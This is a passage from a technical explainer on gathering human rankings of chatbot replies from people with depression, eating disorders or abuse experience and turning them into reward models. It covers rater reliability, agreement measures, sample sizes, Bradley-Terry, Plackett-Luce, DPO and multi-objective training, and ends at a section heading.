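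Some people change an answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. A man who drank heavily while he was depressed may prefer a reply that doesn't mention alcohol but rank it last because he thinks a responsible person would. He is likely to be more honest if he answers alone and the researchers don't know his name. But without his name, they can't invite him back, delete his answers on request or easily tell him from an impostor.

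Other people give everything a high score. Survey researchers call it straightlining when someone chooses the same option all the way down a list. Someone who gives 15 criteria a 7 out of 7 may be rushing, or may think that safety, empathy and accuracy all matter a great deal. Researchers can count the people who gave every criterion the same score, and add one criterion that few would rate highly, such as the use of emojis. They can also subtract each rater's average score from that rater's scores, but this hides whether the rater thought the replies were good or bad overall. Asking for a ranking instead prevents identical scores but makes carelessness harder to spot, because a random ranking looks like any other.

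### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients randomly placed on the left or right and their features listed in a different order.

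In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Three of the repeated choices were easy, and people almost never changed their answers to them. People disagreed with each other on the other three, and departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Given how much individuals varied, roughly one in five pairs of answers from the same person to the same one of these choices didn't match. Only five people were consistent on all six choices.

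People's answers were less stable when their apparent priorities favored the options about equally. Haste doesn't seem to have caused the inconsistency. Leaving out the quickest answers made almost no difference to stability, and on the divisive choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time. Models trained on each person's answers made more mistakes when those answers were less stable. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Repeat tests also require recruiting many more people than will finish. Only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, and those who stay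 may be more careful than those who leave.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a repeat test of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which was written with access to their personal information. Ten participants returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for replies they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", although with so few judgements the gap could be chance. Some of the changed answers may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

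We would see a match rate of 68% if everyone had a settled preference but recorded the wrong one a fifth of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In that case, a reply that everybody preferred would win only 80% of the votes, and even a perfect reward model could predict only 80% of individual answers. The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on the more reliable "much better" judgements. This left 291 of the 673 judgements that had favoured one reply, so they gave up over half of their data.

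None of these studies recruited people for their lived experience. People who have it might give less stable rankings if their symptoms affect memory, or more stable rankings if they care about the subject.

### When a changed answer isn't a mistake

A woman with depression might rank five replies after a week of hardly sleeping and put first the one that says it's all right to do nothing today. Two weeks later, when she is better, she might put it last because she thinks it would have kept her in bed. In a repeat test, this change would count as unreliability, even though each ranking may accurately reflect what she wanted when she made it.

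Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in people's answers, such as a new view formed after reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or wandering attention. Some of their participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had grown tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The researchers concede that they can't tell which from the choices alone.

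Researchers studying mental health support could ask participants a short question about their mood at the start of each session, then repeat some rankings within the session and others weeks later. If a participant's rankings are consistent within each session but change when her mood changes, her mood probably explains the change. If she contradicts herself within half an hour, her answers are probably noisy. The extra questions take more of her time and create a record of her mood that the researchers have to protect.

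They could also show her both rankings and ask what had changed. She should finish the second ranking before seeing the first one again, because people who see their earlier answer tend to say that it still applies.

When someone ranks the same replies differently on a bad day and a better one, it isn't obvious which ranking a developer should use. Averaging the two could put first a reply that suits the person on neither day. If people's messages reveal how they feel, a model could learn to favour one reply for bad days and another for better ones. But a person at their lowest may prefer a reply that agrees they are a burden to everyone, and a chatbot shouldn't learn to send it. Developers face a similar choice between raters with current experience and raters with past experience, and neither group is clearly the better guide.

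### Measuring agreement

Researchers also check whether different people give the same answer. Suppose three raters each choose between a reply that asks a question and one that lists tips, for five messages:

| Message | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Question | Question |
| 2 | Question | Question | Question |
| 3 | Question | Question | Tips |
| 4 | Question | Tips | Question |
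| 5 | Tips | Tips | Tips |

For messages 1, 2 and 5, every pair of raters agrees. For messages 3 and 4, only one of the three pairs does. Average agreement is therefore 73%, but some agreement would occur by chance. Raters chose the question ten times out of 15, so two answers picked at random would match (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Here it is (0.733 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which Suvarna and colleagues used for *ModelCitizens*, is a similar measure based on disagreement. It corrects for small samples, which makes it 0.44 in this example. It also handles missing answers and can treat 6 and 7 on a scale as closer than 1 and 7.

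Both measures can mislead when nearly everybody gives the same answer, so it helps to report the plain percentage as well. If all three raters had preferred the question for message 5 too, they would still have agreed 73% of the time, but kappa would have been −0.15, because chance agreement would have risen to 77%. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a version for two raters, was 0.

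How ties are counted also affects measured agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one judge saw a tie where another had a preference. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that there is no accepted minimum level of agreement.

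### What low agreement means

Raters may disagree because some are careless, because the question is unclear, or because they want different things. The cause can't be identified from an agreement score alone.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed 62% of the time about whether texts contained stigma. Agreement fell to 39% in the next round, when a new annotator joined two returning ones. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the others saw it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the instructions, or may have noticed stigma that the others missed. If the newcomer had a psychiatric diagnosis and the others didn't, dropping the newcomer for disagreeing could remove the only person with the relevant experience.

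Repeating items helps to identify careless raters, because they disagree with their own earlier answers as well as with other people. The 2021 paper on hate speech argues that this check is particularly valuable for subjective tasks, where people may reasonably differ. Each person should still give the same answer when an item is repeated.

If each rater answers consistently but raters still disagree with one another, researchers can check whether the question is causing the disagreement. Over several rounds, Rizvi revised a set of labels for speech hostile to autistic people, and agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate. Much of the improvement came from narrowing the labels from ableist speech in general to anti-autistic speech. But a narrower question may leave out some of what people wanted to report. When consistent raters understand the question in the same way and still disagree,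 they probably hold different views.

### Margins of error

Beikzadeh and colleagues' survey had 335 participants. Suppose 62.7% of a group that size prefer one option. If they were a simple random sample, in which everyone with the condition had the same chance of selection, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.627 × 0.373 / 335) = 0.052

The true share would therefore probably lie within about five percentage points of 62.7%. But if only seven participants had a given diagnosis, a share near 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 37 points. If four of the seven agreed, the true share among people with that diagnosis could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. For a share near 50%, it takes about 97 people to get a margin of ten points and about 385 to get a margin of five. A developer who wants to report on five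 conditions separately, each to within ten points, needs nearly 500 people.

Even seven people can show that a preference exists. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven raters judge 23 pairs of responses, 21 of them chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. The results showed that people can disagree in similar ways, but the researchers don't claim to show how common this is.

The margin of error also covers only chance variation in who gets sampled. Volunteers from a panel aren't a random sample, and interviewing more of them won't reveal what people outside the panel think.

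### Unequal weights

Weighting widens the margin of error because it reduces the effective sample size. A common approximation for the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + CV²), where *n* is the number of people and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average.

In the earlier example of 100 people with eating disorders, the ten men each had a weight of 2.5 and the 90 women each had a weight of about 0.83. The average weight is 1 and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5, so the sample is as informative as 100 / 1.25 = 80 equally weighted people. With more uneven weights and a CV of 1, 335 people would count as about 168, and the margin of error around 62.7% would grow from 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points.

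Oh (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, notes that models are often trained on large health surveys without using the survey weights. Eckman (2025) describes a method called PAIR that uses the weights to duplicate some raters' labels until the mix of raters matches the population. This makes the dataset larger without adding new opinions.

### More people, more messages or more raters

A budget for 1,000 judgements could buy ten from each of 100 people or 100 from each of ten. Recruiting ten people is cheaper, but the developer learns less about the group because answers from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the 100 people provide as much information about average preferences as 526 independent answers, and the ten people provide as much as 92. Asking each person more questions makes sense for a chatbot that adapts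 to its user. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), another study of kidney choices, models of individuals predicted people's choices better than models of groups did.

The developer also has to decide how many people should judge each message. If each message has a right answer and raters independently choose it 80% of the time, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time and the majority of five about 94%. But with five raters per message instead of one, the same money covers only a fifth as many messages. For training a reward model, it is probably better to spend the money on more varied messages than on more raters for each, since random errors partly cancel out across similar messages.

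Measuring disagreement takes far more raters. With ten people rating each message, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that DICES-990, a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, has 123 ratings per item. With that many ratings, the margin falls to about nine points.

A study can combine these approaches. For example, if 200 people can each rank replies to 20 messages in an hour, they could all rank the same four messages, which would show how divided the group is on each to within about seven percentage points. Two more could be repeats of messages the person has already ranked. The remaining 14 messages per person would provide 2,800 rankings, enough to cover 560 more messages with five raters each or 2,800 with one. If people in a pilot rarely rank the repeats the same way, it would be better to find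 out why before choosing between these options, because five tired people ranking the same replies may all make the same mistake.

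## How do rankings become a reward model?

Suppose five people who have had depression rank three replies to the forum post about not answering friends' messages. Reply A asks what has changed lately, reply B offers only sympathy, and reply C lists tips. Three people rank A first, B second and C third. The other two couldn't bear questions when they were ill, so they rank B first, C second and A third.

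Three out of five people rank A first, and A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But a reward model trained on these rankings in the usual way will give B the highest score.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score, and that the chance of someone preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

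P(*i* over *j*) = σ(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *i* and *j* are two replies to the same message, and *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>j</sub> are their scores. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), turns any number *z* into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Discrete choice experiments use the same formula for bundles of features.

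To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then train it on pairs of replies. For each pair, they calculate a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>))

In this formula, *x* is the message, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the reply the rater chose, *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one she rejected, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for a reply *y*, and log is the natural logarithm. If the two replies have the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong change it the most.

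Only the gaps between scores matter because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a reply is good. Ouyang and colleagues gave the scale a meaningful zero by shifting it until the replies their labellers had written scored 0 on average. A project on depression could do the same with replies written by people who have had it. A reply that scored far below zero would then probably be worse than what they would have written.

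### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model works with whole rankings instead of pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks her favourite from all the replies, then her favourite from those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For A over B over C, it is:

P(A, B, C) = *e*^*r*<sub>A</sub> / (*e*^*r*<sub>A</sub> + *e*^*r*<sub>B</sub> + *e*^*r*<sub>C</sub>) × *e*^*r*<sub>B</sub> / (*e*^*r*<sub>B</sub> + *e*^*r*<sub>C</sub>)

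For *K* replies, if *r*<sub>(k)</sub> is the score of the reply in place *k*, the general formula is:

P(ranking) = ∏ *e*^*r*<sub>(k)</sub> / (*e*^*r*<sub>(k)</sub> + *e*^*r*<sub>(k+1)</sub> + … + *e*^*r*<sub>(K)</sub>)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for every place *k* from 1 to *K*. The last term is always 1, because only one reply is left. With two replies, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies how to learn rewards from such rankings. Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early family of open chat models, trained their reward model this way.

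Fitting this model to the five rankings also puts B first. It gives B a 53% chance of being someone's favourite and A a 32% chance, although 60% of the group put A first. A's estimate is lower because the model also counts later choices, and two people passed over A twice.

### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Most developers split rankings into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss. The ten pairs from a ranking of five replies all come from one person, reading once, in one mood. If she skims the best reply and mistakenly ranks it last, four of the ten pairs will be wrong. Some pairs also follow from others, since ranking A above B and B above C puts A above C. The ten pairs can therefore turn out in only 120 ways, one for each order of the five replies, rather than the 1,024 that would be possible if they were independent.

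Ouyang and colleagues found that this matters in practice. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it was enough for the reward model to overfit, which means that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. Each reply appeared in several pairs, so the model had in effect studied it several times. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses:

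loss = −[2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>))

The symbol Σ means adding up the terms for all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. The model now needs to process each reply only once per ranking, which saves computing. Lambert points out that averaging also stops long rankings from dominating. Without averaging, a ranking of nine replies, which has 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

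Averaging doesn't add information, though. In the earlier example, 200 people produced 2,800 rankings of five replies. A developer could claim to have 28,000 comparisons, but the margin of error would still depend mainly on the number of people.

### Why B comes first

The Borda count gives a reply one point for every reply ranked below it. With three replies, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place none. A gets two points from each of three people, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two people, for a total of 7. C gets 2.

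These totals are also the number of pairwise comparisons that each reply won. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all 15 pairs are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They predict the following results:

| Comparison | Share of the five people | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for individual pairs are poor, and the first one has the wrong winner, but each reply's total is right. A's two predicted shares add up to 120%, as do its two actual shares, which is equivalent to winning six comparisons out of ten. The best-fitting scores always reproduce the actual totals, because if a reply had won more often than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit. When every pair is compared equally often, a reply with a higher score also has more predicted wins,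 so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual wins, which is the Borda order.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this happens whenever something that affects people's choices is missing from the reward model's input. The paper calls this missing information "hidden context". In our example, it is whether a person could bear questions when they were ill. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal chances, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

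Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they calculate scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when scores are a weighted sum of features, the fitted scores can contradict the majority even if every pair is compared equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that they can even put option A above option B when everybody prefers B. In the proof, A and B have almost identical features, so the weights that best fit the other options put these two in the wrong order. It isn't clear how often this happens in reward models with thousands of features.

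*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that RLHF respects the majority if one person judges each pair. But with only one judge, the majority is just that person's answer. If one of our five people, picked at random, compared A with B, B would have a 40% chance of being recorded as the winner.

### Is B the wrong answer?

A developer who has to send everyone the same reply could reasonably choose B. Nobody ranked it last, whereas two people in five ranked A last, and a reply that upsets that many readers may be a bad choice even if the rest like it best. The Borda count favours widely acceptable replies, which are arguably what a support chatbot needs.

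But B comes first only because C was on the list. Without C, the same five people would choose A by three votes to two. Near-copies can also change the winner. If the language model had also written a slightly clumsier version of A, which everyone ranked just below the original, A would have beaten B by 11 points to 9. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that this is a particular problem with language models, since they can express the same answer in many slightly different ways. A developer who generates five replies, four of which are lists of tips, has therefore already influenced the result. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a method that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to deal with near-copies, but it is simpler to remove them before anyone ranks the replies.

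Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who liked A had pretended to prefer C to B, A would have come first with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. Few raters will do this arithmetic, but someone who badly wants a chatbot to ask questions might still rank the strongest alternative response last.

### Keeping only the best and worst

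Some projects pool the rankings before training. They add up the points for each reply, then keep only the overall best and worst as a training pair. In our example, the pair is B over C. Reply A, the favourite of three people in five, drops out of the data, so the reward model learns nothing about whether a chatbot should ask questions.

Beikzadeh and colleagues pooled rankings of five replies in this way, with weights of 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 from first place to last. This is a Borda count on another scale. The ordinary Borda points for five places are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and multiplying each by 5 and subtracting 10 gives these weights. If *n* people rank the replies, each reply's total is five times its Borda count, minus 10*n*. Because 10*n* is the same for every reply, both scales put the replies in the same order.

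A developer might try to save A by keeping each person's own best and worst instead. That would give three pairs with A over C and two with B over A. The three people who preferred A to B ranked B in the middle, so the pairs would leave out that preference. B would beat A by two votes to none, although most of the group preferred A.

Dropping the middle places removes the least reliable part of a ranking, but it also leaves only the easiest pairs. Once a chatbot has stopped writing terrible replies, the reward model has to distinguish good replies from mediocre ones, and best-worst pairs provide little training for that. A compromise is to keep pairs that are at least two places apart, which leaves six of the ten pairs from a ranking of five.

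### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. In the *Eeyore* project, professionals compared imitations of a depressed person and judged the replies "equally good" in 16.1% of 317 comparisons and "equally bad" in 1.9%. They preferred one reply in only about 260 comparisons.

Leaving ties out exaggerates people's preferences. Suppose 30 out of 100 people prefer reply A, 20 prefer reply B and 50 see no difference. Without the ties, A appears to win 60% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win for each reply, A wins 55% of the time, and the 50 people who see no difference still affect the scores. This is easy to do in training by including each tied pair once in each direction at half weight, which pulls the two scores together.

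Counting a tie as half a win for each reply still doesn't distinguish "equally good" from "equally bad". Both kinds of tie train the reward model to give the two replies the same score, though a developer would want to send either reply if both are good and neither if both are bad. Asking people separately whether each reply is acceptable would preserve this difference.

### Strength of preference

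The standard loss also treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Lambert describes how the developers of Meta's Llama 2 added a margin *m* to the loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>) − *m*)

The chosen reply must now be ahead by more than *m* before the loss becomes small. For instance, if a rater gave one reply 5 out of 5 and another 2, the margin could be 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the training grew. A small project might still benefit, since it has fewer pairs for learning which differences matter.

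The margin can also represent how much people agree, instead of how strongly one person feels. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set it to 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people split evenly. In our example, B over C would have a margin of 1 and A over B a margin of 0.2. The researchers had no repeated human judgements for their training data, so they used Llama 3 to simulate ten judgements of each pair.

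They tested this on 150 pairs of answers, with three people estimating how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. For questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. Both the improvement and the test were small. A project that has several people rank the same replies can calculate the margin from real votes. The margin is more useful when each pair has been reduced to one label, because training on every person's pairs separately already keeps the scores close together when people split three to two.

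### How DPO uses the same pairs

DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its derivation starts from the aim of RLHF, a new model that earns high rewards while staying close to the starting one. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the new model answers message *x* with reply *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) for the same probability in the starting model. The aim is to maximise:

average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*))]

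The average is over replies that the new model writes, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model, π*, has a known form:

π*(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

It raises the probability of replies with high rewards and lowers that of the others. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the language model:

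*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π*(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for any two replies to one message, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(*y*<sub>c</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub>|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*<sub>r</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>r</sub>|*x*)))

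Training now adjusts the language model directly. Suppose β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer one reply to another. To match that, the odds of the model writing the preferred reply instead of the other must grow about a millionfold. Small changes to each word can produce this, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If both replies have 200 words, making each word about 3.5% more likely in the preferred reply and 3.5% less likely in the other is enough.

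DPO gives the same result in our example. With all 15 pairs, it will raise the probability of B the most relative to the starting model, even though most people preferred A. With only the pooled best and worst, it will train the model to write more replies like B and fewer like C.

### Training for several criteria at once

People may rank the same replies separately for empathy, safety and other criteria. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to such data with multi-objective DPO (MODPO).

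Take two criteria, empathy (E) and safety (S). The developer gives them weights *w*<sub>E</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub> that add up to 1, and wants the language model to maximise the combined reward *w*<sub>E</sub>*r*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*r*<sub>S</sub>. By the same steps as in DPO, the gap in combined reward between two replies equals β*L*, where:

*L* = log(π(*y*<sub>c</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub>|*x*)) − log(π(*y*<sub>r</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>r</sub>|*x*))

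The developer first trains an ordinary reward model for safety. Subtracting its part from the combined gap and dividing by *w*<sub>E</sub> leaves the gap in empathy, which the empathy rankings can teach:

loss = −log σ((β/*w*<sub>E</sub>)*L* − (*w*<sub>S</sub>/*w*<sub>E</sub>)[*r*<sub>S</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*<sub>S</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)])

The safety scores enter as a margin, much as strength of preference did in Llama 2. With more criteria, the margin is the sum of the gaps for the other criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight and divided by *w*<sub>E</sub>.

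Suppose the five people's empathy rankings of A, B and C put B about 1.5 points ahead of C, while the safety reward model puts B two points behind C. With equal weights, the combined gap is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25, so training will shift the language model slightly towards C, even though all five people ranked B above C. If empathy has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, the gap is +0.45 and the model shifts towards B. Training favours B whenever the weight on empathy is above about 0.57.

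The choice of weights can override a unanimous ranking, and in Zhou and colleagues' method, whoever trains the model makes that choice. They trained a series of models with different weights so that different groups could use different models. In their tests on safety and on long answers to questions, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning with several rewards, using about a third of the computation. Beikzadeh and colleagues call the weights "learnable" but set both to one half in their two-criterion model.

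Giving each criterion equal weight doesn't guarantee equal influence. Bradley-Terry scores are further apart when people agree more about the ranking. If nearly everyone agrees about which replies are safe but people differ about empathy, the safety scores will be further apart and will usually determine the overall result. A developer can put the scores on a common scale before weighting them. The people who ranked the replies could also help set the weights, for example by choosing between replies from models trained with different weights. They would then see how each weighting affects the replies, which is hard to tell from the numbers.

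### Small datasets

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts. A project with people who have lived experience may have only a few hundred rankings, which a large model can memorise. Liu, Shi and Sun note that a language model with seven billion parameters typically represents a text with 4,096 numbers. If a project has 300 pairs from separate messages, a weighted sum of those numbers can almost always reproduce every label, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the model has learned people's preferences.

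A reward model trained on a small dataset can become overconfident. If the dataset contains only the pair B over C, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the ideal gap is infinite. Five people agreeing on B doesn't justify that much confidence, because if only 60% of everyone with depression preferred B, five people picked at random would still all choose it about 8% of the time. The usual precaution is to go through the data only once during training. Another is to penalise very high and very low scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their analysis. It can also help to start from a reward model already trained on general preferences, so that the small dataset only has to teach it what is different about the new subject.

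A general reward model may predict the new rankings poorly, so a developer should check how well it does before building on it. The model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.73 with people's estimates on datasets it had trained on, but only 0.38 on two it hadn't. Prompting a language model to act as the judge requires no training, but Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on the standard tests.

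A small dataset also makes it hard to separate style from substance, because accidental patterns in features such as length and bullet points are less likely to cancel out. A reward model that had learned to favour short replies would give a high score to a short, dismissive one. Developers can check for this by changing one feature at a time, for example by rewriting the tips as a paragraph with the same advice and seeing how much the score changes. If it changes a lot, they can ask a few raters whether the format matters to them. If it doesn't, they can add pairs to the training data in which the good and bad replies share the same format.

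High accuracy on validation data, which the developer sets aside during training, can miss these problems. It shows only that the reward model agrees with the labels, and a model that has learned to score bullet points low will agree with them as long as the bad replies have bullet points. Accuracy also depends on how easy the pairs are. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their training labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with each other (72.6%). Beikzadeh and colleagues' reward models reached between 81% and 93%, but on pairs made from the pooled best and worst replies. Even a perfect score on pairs like B over C doesn't show whether a reward model ranks A correctly.

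When the developer splits the data into training and validation sets, all the pairs from one message should stay in the same set. Otherwise A over B and B over C could be in the training data while A over C is in the validation data, and the training pairs would already imply the answer. It also helps to hold out all the rankings from some of the raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the models had learned mostly what the labellers had in common. A larger fall in a study of depression would suggest that the reward model had learned the tastes of particular raters, and that the developer should recruit more raters before collecting more rankings from the same ones.

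These tests only show how a reward model performs on old replies. Once a language model trains against it, the replies will change, and some may score highly because of the reward model's flaws. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's replies and training a new reward model on them. A small project could reserve a quarter of its raters' time for this. If the raters rank the highest-scoring new replies last, those rankings will probably improve the reward model more than another batch of rankings of old replies.

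## What happens to disagreement within the group?

Suppose two women have left violent husbands. One called the police and got out that night. The other planned for eight months because her husband read her messages and she had nowhere to take the children. If they rank replies to a stranger in an abusive marriage, the first may put "leave now" at the top, while the second may put it last because she thinks it could get the stranger killed.

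People who share an experience have often been through different versions of it. They also differ in age, wealth, religion and how they like to be spoken to. A single reward model gives each reply one score, so training it on everyone's rankings resolves their disagreements in some way, even if the developer hasn't considered how.

### A minority with strong needs

Suppose 100 survivors of domestic abuse compare two replies that are identical except that one begins by reminding the reader to delete the conversation. Eighty find the reminder slightly annoying and choose the reply without it. The other 20 had partners who checked their phones, and they choose the reply with the reminder because it could save someone from a beating. The reward model trained on these choices gives the reply without the reminder a higher score, and the chatbot learns to leave the reminder out.

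Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most students gain a little from the change, while poorer ones may never find out how they could afford to go.

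Both outcomes fit the researchers' proof that pooled comparisons rank replies by Borda count when differences like these are hidden from the reward model. Borda count gives every win the same weight, however much is at stake. If the reminder lowers the wellbeing of each of the 80 survivors by one unit and raises that of each of the other 20 by fifty, the average gain is 9.2 units per person, but the reminder still loses 80% of its comparisons.

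Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them. The survivors would still have split 80 to 20 if the 20 had cared only slightly. Comparisons do put replies in the right order when people's differences are random and affect every reply to the same extent, but they can fail when the differences are concentrated on particular replies, like the one with the reminder.

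Researchers could ask how strongly each person feels, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and people who know that strong answers count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Even sincere strong feelings can mislead, since someone very ill with anorexia might desperately want the reply that helps her eat less. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

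### Finding the replies that divide people

A developer can at least find out which replies divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to give each reply an average score μ and a spread σ. In one version, the chance that someone prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is:

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) / √(σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>²))

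Here Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Wider spreads keep the prediction closer to 50%. The method needs only ordinary comparisons and no information about the raters.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They didn't tell the reward model which question each rater had answered. They estimated that the text alone could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, so the method had detected the conflict without that information.

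The researchers also used the spread of scores to make the reward model more cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range instead of at its average. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful replies, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of the prompts, and the best cautious version did so for 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

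Cautious scoring works well when some people find a reply harmful and the rest merely like it. It works poorly for the reminder, because a reply that a fifth of people badly need also has a wide spread and would get a lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the divisive replies. A developer could also show these replies to a few survivors and ask why people might disagree.

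### Voting, averaging or keeping every rating

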